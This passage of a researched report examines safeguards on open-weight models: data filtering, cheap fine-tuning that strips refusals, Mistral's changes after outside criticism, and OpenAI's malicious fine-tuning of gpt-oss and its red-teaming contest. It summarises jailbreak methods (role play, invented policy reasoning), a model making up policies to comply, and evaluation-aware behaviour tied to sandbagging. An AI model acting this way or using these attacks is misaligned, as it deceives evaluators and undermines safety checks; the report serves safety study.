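Filtering mainly affected predictions for viral proteins, and its effect grew with model size. The largest unfiltered model was much better than the smallest at predicting mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models made only 36 percent of that gain, but 99 percent of the corresponding gain on other proteins. Most of the effect came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family barely changed.

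Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. This restored almost all the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 in processor time for the largest model. The cost rose steeply with size, from about $1 at 150 million parameters to about $15 at 650 million, so they think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They trained each model only once and used a single design, so the exact trend is uncertain.

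Part of this also applies to language models. Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering had more effect on larger language models, the largest with 5 billion parameters. Restoring what filtering had removed also cost a similar amount, about $50 for Deep Ignorance and under $80 in Maiwald and colleagues' study, which is too little to deter anyone with a serious purpose.

Protein models and language models differ in how easily an attacker can get the missing training data. Anyone can download viral protein sequences from public databases, so an attacker can replace what the developer removed. Written expertise on weapons is scattered, and some of it is secret. The protein study shows how weak filtering is once an attacker has the missing data. A language model's developer can hope that the data will be harder to get. The study can't settle questions about refusals, which protein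 models don't have, or about information supplied in a chatbot's prompt.

An attacker also needs the skill to fine-tune a model, but this barrier may be falling. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organisation GovAI, lists helping people remove safeguards from open-weight biological models as one way language models could add to the danger. GovAI concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them.

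### What researchers had not solved by 2026

Casper and colleagues described 16 unsolved technical problems in March 2026. Casper and O'Brien view filtering favourably, but they had also led Deep Ignorance, so they are partly judging their own work. They are nonetheless frank about filtering's limits.

A developer first has to decide what to remove from the training data, which is difficult when the same knowledge has good and bad uses. Network defenders, for example, need to know much of what attackers know. Results also depend on how the developer builds the filter, and OpenAI's filtering proved ineffective in gpt-oss. More capable models may need stricter filters because they learn from fewer examples and may infer some of the missing facts from harmless text. A developer may discover that a filter has failed only at the end of a long and expensive training run.

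Nobody had tested whether a model trained on filtered data would help an attacker less on a realistic task than one trained on unfiltered data if both had a search engine. Human experts search better than novices, so models trained on more of a subject may also search it better. If so, filtering would still give some protection when a user can look things up.

There was also no standard way to test any of these safeguards. Attacks vary in their training data, settings and length, and one team may count steps while another counts tokens or money. Casper and colleagues warn that this lets developers choose tests that favour a superficial defence. They also suggest that training after the main run may never remove some kinds of knowledge deeply enough, and that tamper resistance may never create a meaningful barrier if thousands of fine-tuning steps cost tens of dollars.

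Developers could avoid part of the problem by delaying full release, though the protection ends once they publish all the weights. While they look for unexpected misuse, they could restrict the model to a limited group of users or keep part of it on their own servers. The second option slows the model down, because the user's computer and the server must exchange data for every word fragment, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small.

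### What a developer could have done each year

In 2024, no developer could reasonably have shipped tamper-resistant refusals. Meta released Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 before Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR in August. Meta could in principle have used TAR in Llama 3.2, but the model would have lost most of its ability in mathematics, and the defence failed when somebody repeated the attack. Meta's failure to fix the flaw that year is therefore weak evidence that it ignored the researchers who had found it.

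Meta's failure to report the flaw is harder to excuse, because it could have cheaply fine-tuned the refusals out of a copy and tested it without reducing the released model's ability. According to Casper and colleagues, when they published their survey, gpt-oss was still the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release. Developers also could no longer say that testing required special tools after Dombrowski and colleagues released theirs for free in July 2025.

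Meta's Llama 4 came out in April 2025, four months before Deep Ignorance, and OpenAI's gpt-oss came out in the same month as the paper. Developers must filter training data before the main training run starts, so neither company could have used these results. Both already knew the general idea, since they were among several leading developers that had mentioned filtering harmful material by then. Deep Ignorance found that none of these developers had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked that the filter worked. Publishing those details would not have made the models less capable either.

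By 2026, a developer starting a new model could reasonably have filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and added circuit breaking. Deep Ignorance reports that the filter used less than 1 percent of training compute, with no measured loss outside biology. The loss within biology is less certain, because a word search that discards one document in twelve will discard a good deal of harmless science. A company selling to hospitals or drug makers might find that loss too great, and would then have to do the extra checking that the milder filter requires or accept a model with more knowledge of hazardous biology.

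That would have kept some dangerous knowledge from careless users and from attackers who lacked good data, but it would not have stopped anyone from removing the model's refusals. Developers still had no defence against such removal that had held up under outside testing without badly damaging the model.

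## What did Mistral change after outsiders criticized its models?

When Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, the model refused so few requests that an attacker hardly needed to alter it. Within days, a safety researcher published a list of its harmful answers. Mistral then added a warning and offered an optional safety instruction. Over the next three years it released two filters, and its newer models refuse more by default. Mistral described most of these changes without mentioning its critics.

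### A warning added after release

In its launch post of 27 September 2023, Mistral (2023) said people could use Mistral 7B "without restrictions". It also offered Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat version fine-tuned on public collections of instructions. Mistral first shared the weights through a peer-to-peer download link, which works as long as anyone shares the file.

Paul Röttger, who had led the work on XSTest, compiled 178 questions and the Mistral model's answers. According to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, the model readily discussed killing a spouse and the supposed benefits of ethnic cleansing. Its refusals were inconsistent. It suggested a therapist when asked how to beat a wife, but answered a question about attacking a woman in the street.

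Röttger mainly complained that Mistral had not mentioned safety or published any safety tests. He thought a company sharing an unmoderated model should say so from the start. 404 Media found from an archived copy of Mistral's launch post that the company added a passage about moderation after Röttger posted his results. The passage describes the chat model as a quick demonstration that "does not have any moderation mechanism" and invites the community to help make it respect guardrails. Mistral also added a similar line on Hugging Face after the release.

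The warning counts as a matching change because Mistral did not credit Röttger. The evidence for his influence is stronger than timing alone, since the warning included the statement he had found missing. But Mistral changed only its documentation, so anyone who repeated his questions on the same weights would have got the same kind of answers.

### An instruction instead of refusal training

Mistral next offered a system prompt that operators could add to make the model more cautious. *Mistral 7B*, a paper by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, includes the prompt. The paper cites votes counted on 6 October 2023, so it came out after the criticism. One of the prompt's four sentences instructs the model to avoid "harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content".

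Unlike refusal training, a system prompt does not change the model's weights, so it protects an application only if the operator includes it. An operator can remove Mistral's prompt by deleting a paragraph, while removing Llama 2's refusals took some training and up to $200.

With the prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in Mistral's test. The prompt also made the model slightly less useful, lowering its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 6.84 to 6.58. Llama 2's system prompt lowered it further, to 6.38. Jiang and colleagues presented the balance between usefulness and caution as each operator's choice.

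Mistral also showed that the model could act as its own filter by classifying prompts or answers as acceptable or as one of three unacceptable types. It recognised 95.6 percent of acceptable prompts, and 99.4 percent of the prompts it labelled acceptable were in fact acceptable. In a balanced set of 1,000 prompts, it would wrongly flag about 22 of the 500 acceptable ones and let through about three of the 500 unacceptable ones. These are good results, but Mistral chose the test prompts itself.

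Röttger and colleagues independently tested the model on XSTest. Without the safety prompt, it answered nearly all the safe questions but complied with most of the unsafe ones. Adding the prompt made it refuse unsafe requests much more often, but also increased refusals of harmless ones. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), which tested 11 open models on 100 dangerous requests, also found that a well-written safety prompt fixed some weaknesses but not all. It recommended such prompts as a first line of defence.

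Mistral's safety prompt is another change that matches the criticism. Mistral's paper does not mention the criticism and presents the prompt as a tool for public-facing applications, similar to Meta's prompt for Llama 2. To show that its prompt caused less over-refusal than Meta's, Mistral asked both models how to kill a Linux process. XSTest contains a very similar question, but the paper does not cite it.

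Mistral trained its next major model, Mixtral, to refuse some requests, but Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals with the same cheap fine-tuning they had used on Llama 2.

### A filter for customers

In November 2024, Mistral released the moderation service it used in its own chatbot, Le Chat (Mistral, 2024). Customers send text to Mistral's servers, where a language model sorts it into nine categories, including personal information and unqualified advice. One version classifies isolated text, and the other classifies the last message of a conversation based on the earlier messages too, because context can change whether a message is harmful.

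The moderation service did not change the weights that people had downloaded. Businesses running their own copy could send its output to Mistral for checking, but then they would depend on Mistral's servers. Mistral attributed the launch to growing interest in such filters across industry and research, and did not cite a flaw that outsiders had found. In its 2023 paper, the company had already suggested using Mistral 7B as a moderator and listed unqualified advice among the things to catch.

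A filter can also make it hard to tell what a safety score measures. MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* gives an overall rating of "Very Good", the second-best of five grades, on a French-language benchmark, but that rating covers the model and a filter together, not the weights alone.

### The Pixtral report

In May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI reported that, on average, 68 percent of its test prompts produced harmful content from two Mistral models that accept images as well as text, Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12B. Its *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) describes 500 prompts about the sexual exploitation of children and 200 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Enkrypt AI turned the prompts into combinations of text and images, and people helped review the written replies.

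The report compares Pixtral-Large with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It lists Pixtral-Large as 60 times as likely to produce material about child exploitation, but gives two figures for weapons, 18 times and 40 times. If the report's 90 percent success rate for the 200 weapons prompts applies to Pixtral-Large, a ratio of 18 means that a competitor failed on about ten prompts, and a ratio of 40 means four or five. With so few failures, a handful of replies could account for the difference between the two ratios. Pixtral's high failure rates are more informative than either ratio.

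Enkrypt AI also had a commercial interest in the result. It sells software that detects and blocks harmful output, and it recommended filters and continuous monitoring like those it offers. This interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, but it doesn't account for the partly redacted replies reproduced in the report.

The company accessed Pixtral-Large through Amazon's cloud service and Pixtral-12B through Mistral's own platform. It did not need the weights, so its report is weak evidence that publishing weights helps outsiders find flaws. The report does show that paying customers could get harmful replies six months after Mistral launched its moderation service.

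Mistral told Euronews that it had "a zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the results in detail (Davies, 2025, *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*). It also said it was partnering on such testing with Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, but Thorn told Euronews that the two were in discussions and were not then doing any such testing. Mistral acknowledged the report but promised only to study it, so this does not count as an acknowledged response.

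### More refusals, but easy to get around

Young compared two Mistral Small models and found that the newer one refused harmful requests 18 percentage points more often, but this lead disappeared once he edited the weights. *Hannibal Mistral*, an outside test posted on the forum LessWrong, covers six later models from December 2025 to May 2026, including Mistral Large 3. It also found some improvement, concluding that the models' default safety had "hardened a bit", but all six still failed to refuse harmful requests presented as simple role play.

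These results suggest that Mistral strengthened the refusals in its downloadable weights, which neither its safety prompt nor its moderation service had done, but they don't show why. They also don't show whether Mistral had fixed the flaws in Pixtral, because neither test repeated Enkrypt AI's image prompts.

Mistral still expected operators to control its models through instructions. In the model card for Large 3, Mistral advertised "strong adherence" to system prompts. This helps an operator who wants a cautious model, but it may equally help someone who wants an unrestricted one.

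### Why Mistral leaves moderation to others

Mistral has given two arguments for its approach. In 2023 it said that open development was the surest way to fight censorship and bias, and that public institutions and companies could audit open models for flaws. *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that the business deploying a model should set the rules, because the same text may be acceptable in a tool for cybersecurity research and harmful on a mental-health platform, and no single list of forbidden content would suit both.

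Shieldstral, released on 4 August 2026, puts this argument into practice. It is a companion safeguard with 3 billion parameters that anyone can download and run on a single graphics processor. An operator writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image is safe to show to a child, and supplies the content to judge. Shieldstral gives the words "yes" and "no" a raw score each, and converts the two scores into a probability:

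probability of "yes" = e^(score for "yes") / (e^(score for "yes") + e^(score for "no"))

If "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 0, the probability of "yes" is about 0.88. The operator sets the probability at which the application blocks something. To teach Shieldstral to follow unfamiliar rules, Mistral took sets of easily confused policies and had a language model rewrite safe text to break one policy but not a similar one.

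Shieldstral checks images as well as text, so it fits the Pixtral findings better than the text-only moderation service of 2024. When Mistral announced Shieldstral, 15 months after the report, it mentioned neither those findings nor Enkrypt AI, so this too is a matching change. Mistral linked the release to its membership of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that includes NVIDIA. People who run their own copy of a model can also run Shieldstral as a filter, which they could not do with the moderation service, but it does not alter the model.

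Mistral's argument is persuasive for subjects on which legitimate businesses disagree. It is much weaker for grooming children or improving nerve agents, which hardly any legitimate business would want a model to help with. Mistral could build refusals on those subjects into every model and let customers decide what else to block. Users could still remove these refusals, but the refusals would protect businesses that forgot to install a filter.

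### Mistral Large 4

Mistral took more precautions with Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, than it had with Mistral 7B. On 6 October 2026 it offered a preview through its own servers and held back the weights. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities were to test the model for about three weeks. Mistral released the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October, two days later than planned, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

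Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that some testers were to receive a version with fewer safety restrictions, which would give them a better idea of what the model could do without its refusals. Mistral's version may still be less dangerous than one a determined attacker makes by fine-tuning.

Mistral said in its release post that it had worked with security companies to test how well the model reproduces and repairs software flaws. Those tests show how useful the model is to defenders, but not how much it would help an attacker. According to news.at, Mistral acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adjusted its safeguards accordingly.

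Mistral also reported that Large 4 refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests from three public test collections, compared with 95 percent for the preview and 94 percent for Kimi K3, the next-best open model in its comparison. At those rates, Large 4 would answer about 34 of 1,000 such requests, and the preview would answer 50. Mistral ran the tests itself, and they covered only cyberattacks. The result applies to the model with its refusals intact, but the licence allows people to train the model further, which could weaken them.

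People who download Large 4 also don't get some of the protection that Mistral's customers receive. Mistral warned that the safeguards on its servers do not automatically carry over to copies that others run, according to the Russian news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Mistral adjusts its safeguards based on live monitoring, but it can't monitor or update those copies.

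Mistral held back the weights for three weeks, which resembles the staged release that Casper and colleagues had discussed in March. Mistral said it had used feedback from the preview to improve the model, but it did not link the higher refusal rate to any particular flaw that testers had found.

### Did European rules prompt the newer documents?

European law is a serious rival explanation for Mistral's newer safety documents. In July 2025 the European Union (EU) published the final version of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act. The legal duties began on 2 August. Mistral had reportedly committed to the code (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Because developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release, the code encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings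 to businesses that use their models.

Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had at that time published only a framework for moderating inputs, without further testing of what its models could do. According to Red Hot Cyber, Mistral released the Mistral 3 models in December 2025 with technical documentation for several versions and material on governance and risk in an "AI Governance Hub". Enkrypt AI had also recommended better risk documentation in May, so either its recommendation or the law could explain the new documents. The law is the more likely explanation, because Mistral had to comply with it regardless of criticism and the documents covered a whole range of models rather than the flaws reported in Pixtral.

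The new documents still left gaps. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave Mistral no credit for disclosing how it crawled the web for training data. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, a model card for a later model, lists the method of collecting training data as "undisclosed" and tells businesses to test the model for their own uses.

The EU duties are a weaker explanation for the 2023 warning and safety prompt, which came nearly two years before the duties began. Their influence on Large 4 is harder to judge. The AI Act exempts freely licensed models from some duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which regulators presume when training uses a very large amount of computing. news.at found no statement in Mistral's documents of how Large 4 is classified, so it is unclear how much of the model's safety work the law required.

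## Did earlier findings shape gpt-oss, and what followed the flaws found in it?

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b (about 117 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-20b (about 21 billion). According to Fortune (2025), it had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2. By then, outsiders had spent nearly two years showing how cheaply anyone could remove the refusals of Llama and other open-weight models, and OpenAI assumed that people would do the same to gpt-oss. Before release, it made deliberately harmful versions of the larger model and measured how dangerous they were, but it did not make the refusals harder to remove. Outsiders later found flaws in gpt-oss, but nobody can yet check whether OpenAI has corrected them, because it does not appear to have released a successor by December 2026.

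### The outside research that OpenAI cited

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's test, which the company calls malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They begin by criticizing how other developers had assessed their models. Recent open-weight releases, they write, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, came with figures for how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Those figures apply to the released version, not to one that an attacker has altered.

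They do not cite the Llama 2 experiments by Lermen, Gade and colleagues, the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, or Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal ablation. They do cite Xianjun Yang and colleagues, who in October 2023 used fine-tuning to undo the safety training of several models, including Llama 2. They also cite Tamirisa and colleagues, who tried to make Llama 3 tamper-resistant, and the later study in which Qi, Wei and colleagues broke that defence. They list three altered versions of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as examples of "uncensored" models already in circulation. One of the three was a small Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further.

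OpenAI tied its malicious fine-tuning test to the flaw and cited outsiders who had demonstrated it, partly on another company's models, so the test is an acknowledged response to their findings. This fits the 2026 open letter's argument that many teams could act on a vulnerability. But the new kind of test did not remove the flaw.

OpenAI also had its own reasons to run the test. Eric Wallace, who led the work, had co-written one of the papers it cites, a 2024 study of covert malicious fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues had weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI quotes what it calls its longstanding view that a developer releasing weights should test the ways "a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". The citations show that OpenAI's researchers knew of the outside work, but OpenAI might well have run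 the test without it.

### How OpenAI made the hostile versions

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and the ability to collect specialist data. This attacker could spend at least a million dollars on processor time but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Lermen and colleagues had spent less than $200 on removing Llama 2's refusals. OpenAI went further and tested how much an attacker could increase gpt-oss's dangerous abilities as well as reduce its refusals.

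The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a reward for good results, and has its weights adjusted so that similar attempts become more likely. They worked on a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, in three parts:

1. To remove refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost none of them, and it kept its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.
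2. To increase its ability in biology, they trained it to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it biology questions from public and internal collections. They also had o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, insert mistakes into ordinary laboratory procedures for gpt-oss to find.
3. To increase its ability in hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a competitor must break into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

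Before outsiders had the weights, the first part confirmed that gpt-oss shared the flaw they had found in Llama. OpenAI did not publish the hostile versions and described how it trained them only in general terms.

For comparison, the researchers tested o3, using a non-refusing version for the biology questions. They also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They did not fine-tune any of these to be malicious.

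### What the hostile versions could do

OpenAI used four main biology tests, with scores from human experts as a reference:

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Hostile gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Higher | Lower |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 63% or 80%, depending on the method | Between the two | One point higher |
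| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Lower |

The released model scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge. The researchers attributed the improvement in biology partly to removing refusals and partly to greater ability.

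Hostile gpt-oss stayed below o3 on all of these tests except Tacit Knowledge, where the result depends on which version OpenAI tested. o3 came first in the model card's results for the release version, but not in Wallace and colleagues' results for the near-final model. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the hostile model performed about as well as o3 on average and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a web browser. SecureBio's wider assessment, in which people also tried to get dangerous help from the hostile model, still found it less reliable and less thorough than o3.

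Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking. On professional-level challenges, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and the hostile model scored three percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's card. OpenAI also had the models try to carry out an attack from start to finish in five simulated computer networks, and no model succeeded in any of them unaided.

Wallace and colleagues give two reasons for the small improvement. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals did not help. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or stopping too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. Even after training with a browser, it did not try to browse in 74 percent of attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4 percent.

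An attacker can compensate for a low success rate by trying again. The researchers estimated how much this would help with the following formula:

percentage of challenges solved = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α reflects how much repeated attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, each attempt is independent, and a model with a 10 percent chance per attempt would solve about 72 percent of challenges within 12 attempts. If α is 0.5, because the model tends to repeat the same mistakes, it would solve only about 31 percent. These values are invented. When the researchers fitted the formula to their results, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an attacker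 targeting a live system would probably be noticed long before then.

### What OpenAI removed from the training data

OpenAI also filtered hazardous material, especially on biological weapons, out of the pre-training data. It reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, a hosted model, so it did not design this safeguard in response to findings about open weights. For gpt-oss, it also roughly halved the data it used from several biology collections.

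Reducing the biology data in gpt-oss's training had little measurable effect on its biology performance. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, a hosted model trained on the full biology collections, and compared it with a version of gpt-oss that also had its refusals removed. The two had similar general ability, so gpt-oss should have done worse on biology if the missing data mattered, but it did about as well.

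OpenAI's comparison is a weaker test of filtering than the one in Deep Ignorance, where O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed every flagged document. When only half of a collection is removed, a model may still learn the same facts from the rest. The comparison therefore shows that using less biology data achieved little, but it does not isolate the effect of the GPT-4o filters.

OpenAI does not say how many documents its filters removed or how it decided which were hazardous. Outsiders can test gpt-oss on hazardous topics, but they can't tell from the model card whether a correct answer came from hazardous documents the filters missed or was inferred from harmless ones.

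### The argument for releasing the weights

OpenAI's case for the release depends on five claims:

1. Attackers can remove refusals, so a developer should judge an open-weight model without them.
2. OpenAI's fine-tuning came close to the most that a capable attacker could achieve.
3. The resulting models were, overall, no more dangerous than o3.
4. o3 was below the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.
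5. Other open-weight models could already do most of what gpt-oss could do in biology.

The first four claims concern absolute risk. If all four are true, even a hostile gpt-oss is below the High level. The fifth claim concerns marginal risk, the danger one more release adds to what is already available. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the hostile models had not reached the High level.

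The evidence for the first claim is very strong, and includes OpenAI's own success in removing the refusals. It is harder to judge whether the fine-tuning was strong enough. OpenAI used the same training software as for its own leading models, which few attackers could match. It also tried several other ways to make gpt-oss better at hacking, including training it on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, and none raised scores by more than four percentage points. The researchers therefore probably did not miss an easy improvement.

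They could still have missed a difficult one. Their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although other teams had got better results by having several AI agents divide up the work. They also did not continue pre-training on the documents that had been filtered out, though they acknowledge this might have added more knowledge than reinforcement learning did.

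The test may also have assumed too limited an attacker, since METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, pointed out that it left out anyone with greater resources. For example, a biology company might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the result. An attacker could then start from a model that the company had spent far more than a million dollars improving.

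OpenAI's tests are also limited by their date, because it ran them in 2025 and people can keep using the weights indefinitely. OpenAI notes in its model card that the hacking results are probably lower bounds, since better software around the model could raise them substantially. Later attackers can also use newer models to write training examples, as OpenAI used o3. OpenAI tried to improve gpt-oss with solutions from o3's forerunner and failed, which suggests that this may not be easy, but that model was only somewhat stronger than gpt-oss. A fair estimate of risk would have to be repeated as methods improve, and OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss if the estimate changed.

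The comparison with o3 also leaves out OpenAI's greater control over a hosted model, where it can close the account of someone who misuses it. Wallace and colleagues partly allow for this by using a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what someone could get from the hosted model through clever prompting. That makes the comparison of the two models' abilities fairer, but someone misusing o3 would still risk being caught.

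### Does a crowded field justify another release?

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models may make the other models look less dangerous than they are. OpenAI trained gpt-oss for malicious use and gave it a web browser, but tested the others largely unmodified, using prompts to get around their refusals. If an unmodified rival matched the maliciously trained gpt-oss, a maliciously trained version of that rival might do even better. OpenAI reasonably concluded that the true difference between gpt-oss and the other models was probably smaller than it had measured.

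gpt-oss did have a clear lead on one test. On TroubleshootingBench, both the released model and the hostile version outscored the other open-weight models by more than chance would explain. This test uses procedures that experts had carried out themselves and that are not available online, so a model can't do well by remembering published answers. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release might add a small amount of new biological risk.

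The verdict also depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, and the hostile version of gpt-oss generally outperformed it. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI then concluded that other open-weight models had caught up. If testing had finished a few weeks earlier, gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger step forward.

Any developer can argue that its model adds little risk beyond that of existing models, and each release makes this argument easier for the next one. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on some measure of danger, and experts consider 80 unacceptable. If every new model scores three points more than the best existing one, each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, yet the tenth release reaches 80. Wallace and colleagues warn of this pattern and say that developers should also consider absolute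 risk. Comparison with other models may support releasing a model that is safe in absolute terms, but it can't replace the judgement of whether the model is safe.

The absolute judgement depends on the claim that o3 was below the High level, which outsiders could not check because OpenAI had not published the scores that would put a model at that level. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA, which tests finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The conclusion that o3 was not highly dangerous therefore seemed to depend heavily on that one test. The choice of threshold can also change a result. On Tacit Knowledge, every model OpenAI tested beat 63 percent, the score of an expert who does better than four fifths of the others, but none beat 80 percent, the score from taking the experts' most common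 answers.

### What the outside reviewers asked for

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked most urgent.

Several of these changed the test itself. OpenAI added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, created TroubleshootingBench as a second test of that skill, and replaced an outdated virology test. It tried giving the hacking model several possible next steps to choose from. It also reported refusals separately from other failures, described its imagined attacker more clearly and explained where the expert scores came from.

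OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations and published its reasons:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for declining |
|---|---|
| Generate several attempts and select the best in every test | It had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from repeating the rest |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly | No other test provided the same information |
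| Measure how much an open model could add by answering where a hosted model refuses | Hosted models rarely refused these mostly harmless test questions, so the result would show little about real malicious tasks |

The last reason is sound for the tests OpenAI had, but it doesn't address the important possibility that someone might use a hosted model for most of a dangerous project and an open-weight model only for the few steps the hosted model won't help with. Testing this would require more openly malicious questions.

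METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and described six as highly urgent. It judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of the six and partly carried out the other, which asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning it had fixed the scores in advance. It did not disclose the scores, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for fixing them. METR counted eight of its recommendations as implemented, while OpenAI counted nine. The difference is probably the recommendation on criteria, which OpenAI lists among those it adopted.

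The review was narrow. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked from a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. The UK AI Security Institute recommends more demanding audits of open-weight models, in which auditors have full access to the model and can estimate the worst harm after hostile fine-tuning.

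METR had also signed a non-disclosure agreement, so OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft. METR complied and said the removal had not altered its conclusions.

These reviewers clearly influenced OpenAI, which documented what it changed at their request. But they worked under contract before the release, so their influence is not evidence that publishing weights leads to fixes. They also changed how OpenAI measured risk more than they changed the model. METR suggested one way to reduce the risk, marked it as low priority, and recorded that OpenAI had not adopted it.

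### Half a million dollars for new flaws

OpenAI invited the public to attack gpt-oss on the day it released the model. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company offered $500,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, for finding vulnerabilities in gpt-oss-20b. The prizes were for problems nobody had previously identified, Weedon (2025) noted in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*. The competition had more than 600 teams and 5,900 participants, according to the Munich Center for Machine Learning's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025).

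With the competition, OpenAI sought outside scrutiny more actively than Meta had with its reporting forms for Llama 2. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told reporters he hoped the release would make new kinds of research possible, and the competition paid people to do some of it. The entrants' findings could improve a later model, the software around gpt-oss or the advice to its users, but not the copies already in circulation. The competition also covered only the smaller model, and OpenAI had done its malicious fine-tuning only on the larger one.

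Several teams found problems related to how gpt-oss reasons before it answers. OpenAI had used deliberative alignment to teach the model to refuse, and the model often refers to its "policy" when deciding whether to comply. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, ndurner writes that an entry by Charles Ye and a colleague showed that invented reasoning about policy could mislead the model. Shuo Chen's team, which MCML says finished in the top 20, reported systemic weaknesses in safeguards that depend on reasoning.

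The entrant ndurner received an honorable mention for a different finding. ndurner's *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes "evaluation-aware" inconsistency, in which the model's behaviour depends on whether a task looks like a test. The jury linked this work to sandbagging, or performing below one's ability in an evaluation. If the larger model did this too, tests could underestimate what it can do. OpenAI's method offers some protection because it rewarded the hostile models for succeeding at the kinds of task it then tested.

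Holistic AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, was among the ten winners. It studied what can go wrong when a model is part of a larger system that acts on a user's behalf, and concluded that companies need to test the whole system. It used the announcement to promote its own product for such testing, but the finding is still relevant to gpt-oss, which OpenAI had trained to browse the web and run code.

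Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago, were more impressed by gpt-oss-20b's safeguards. They spent about 15 hours attacking the model and found it exceptionally resistant to prompt-only attacks. They could read its full reasoning, which OpenAI had left visible partly so that researchers could study it. In failed attacks, the reasoning followed a simple, uniform pattern. When the model complied with a harmful request, it sometimes made up a new policy that allowed the request.

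The Chicago team's result is compatible with the competition entries, because a model may withstand one team for 15 hours and still have weaknesses that some of 600 teams will find over several weeks. Neither result is much evidence of what someone could do by fine-tuning the weights.

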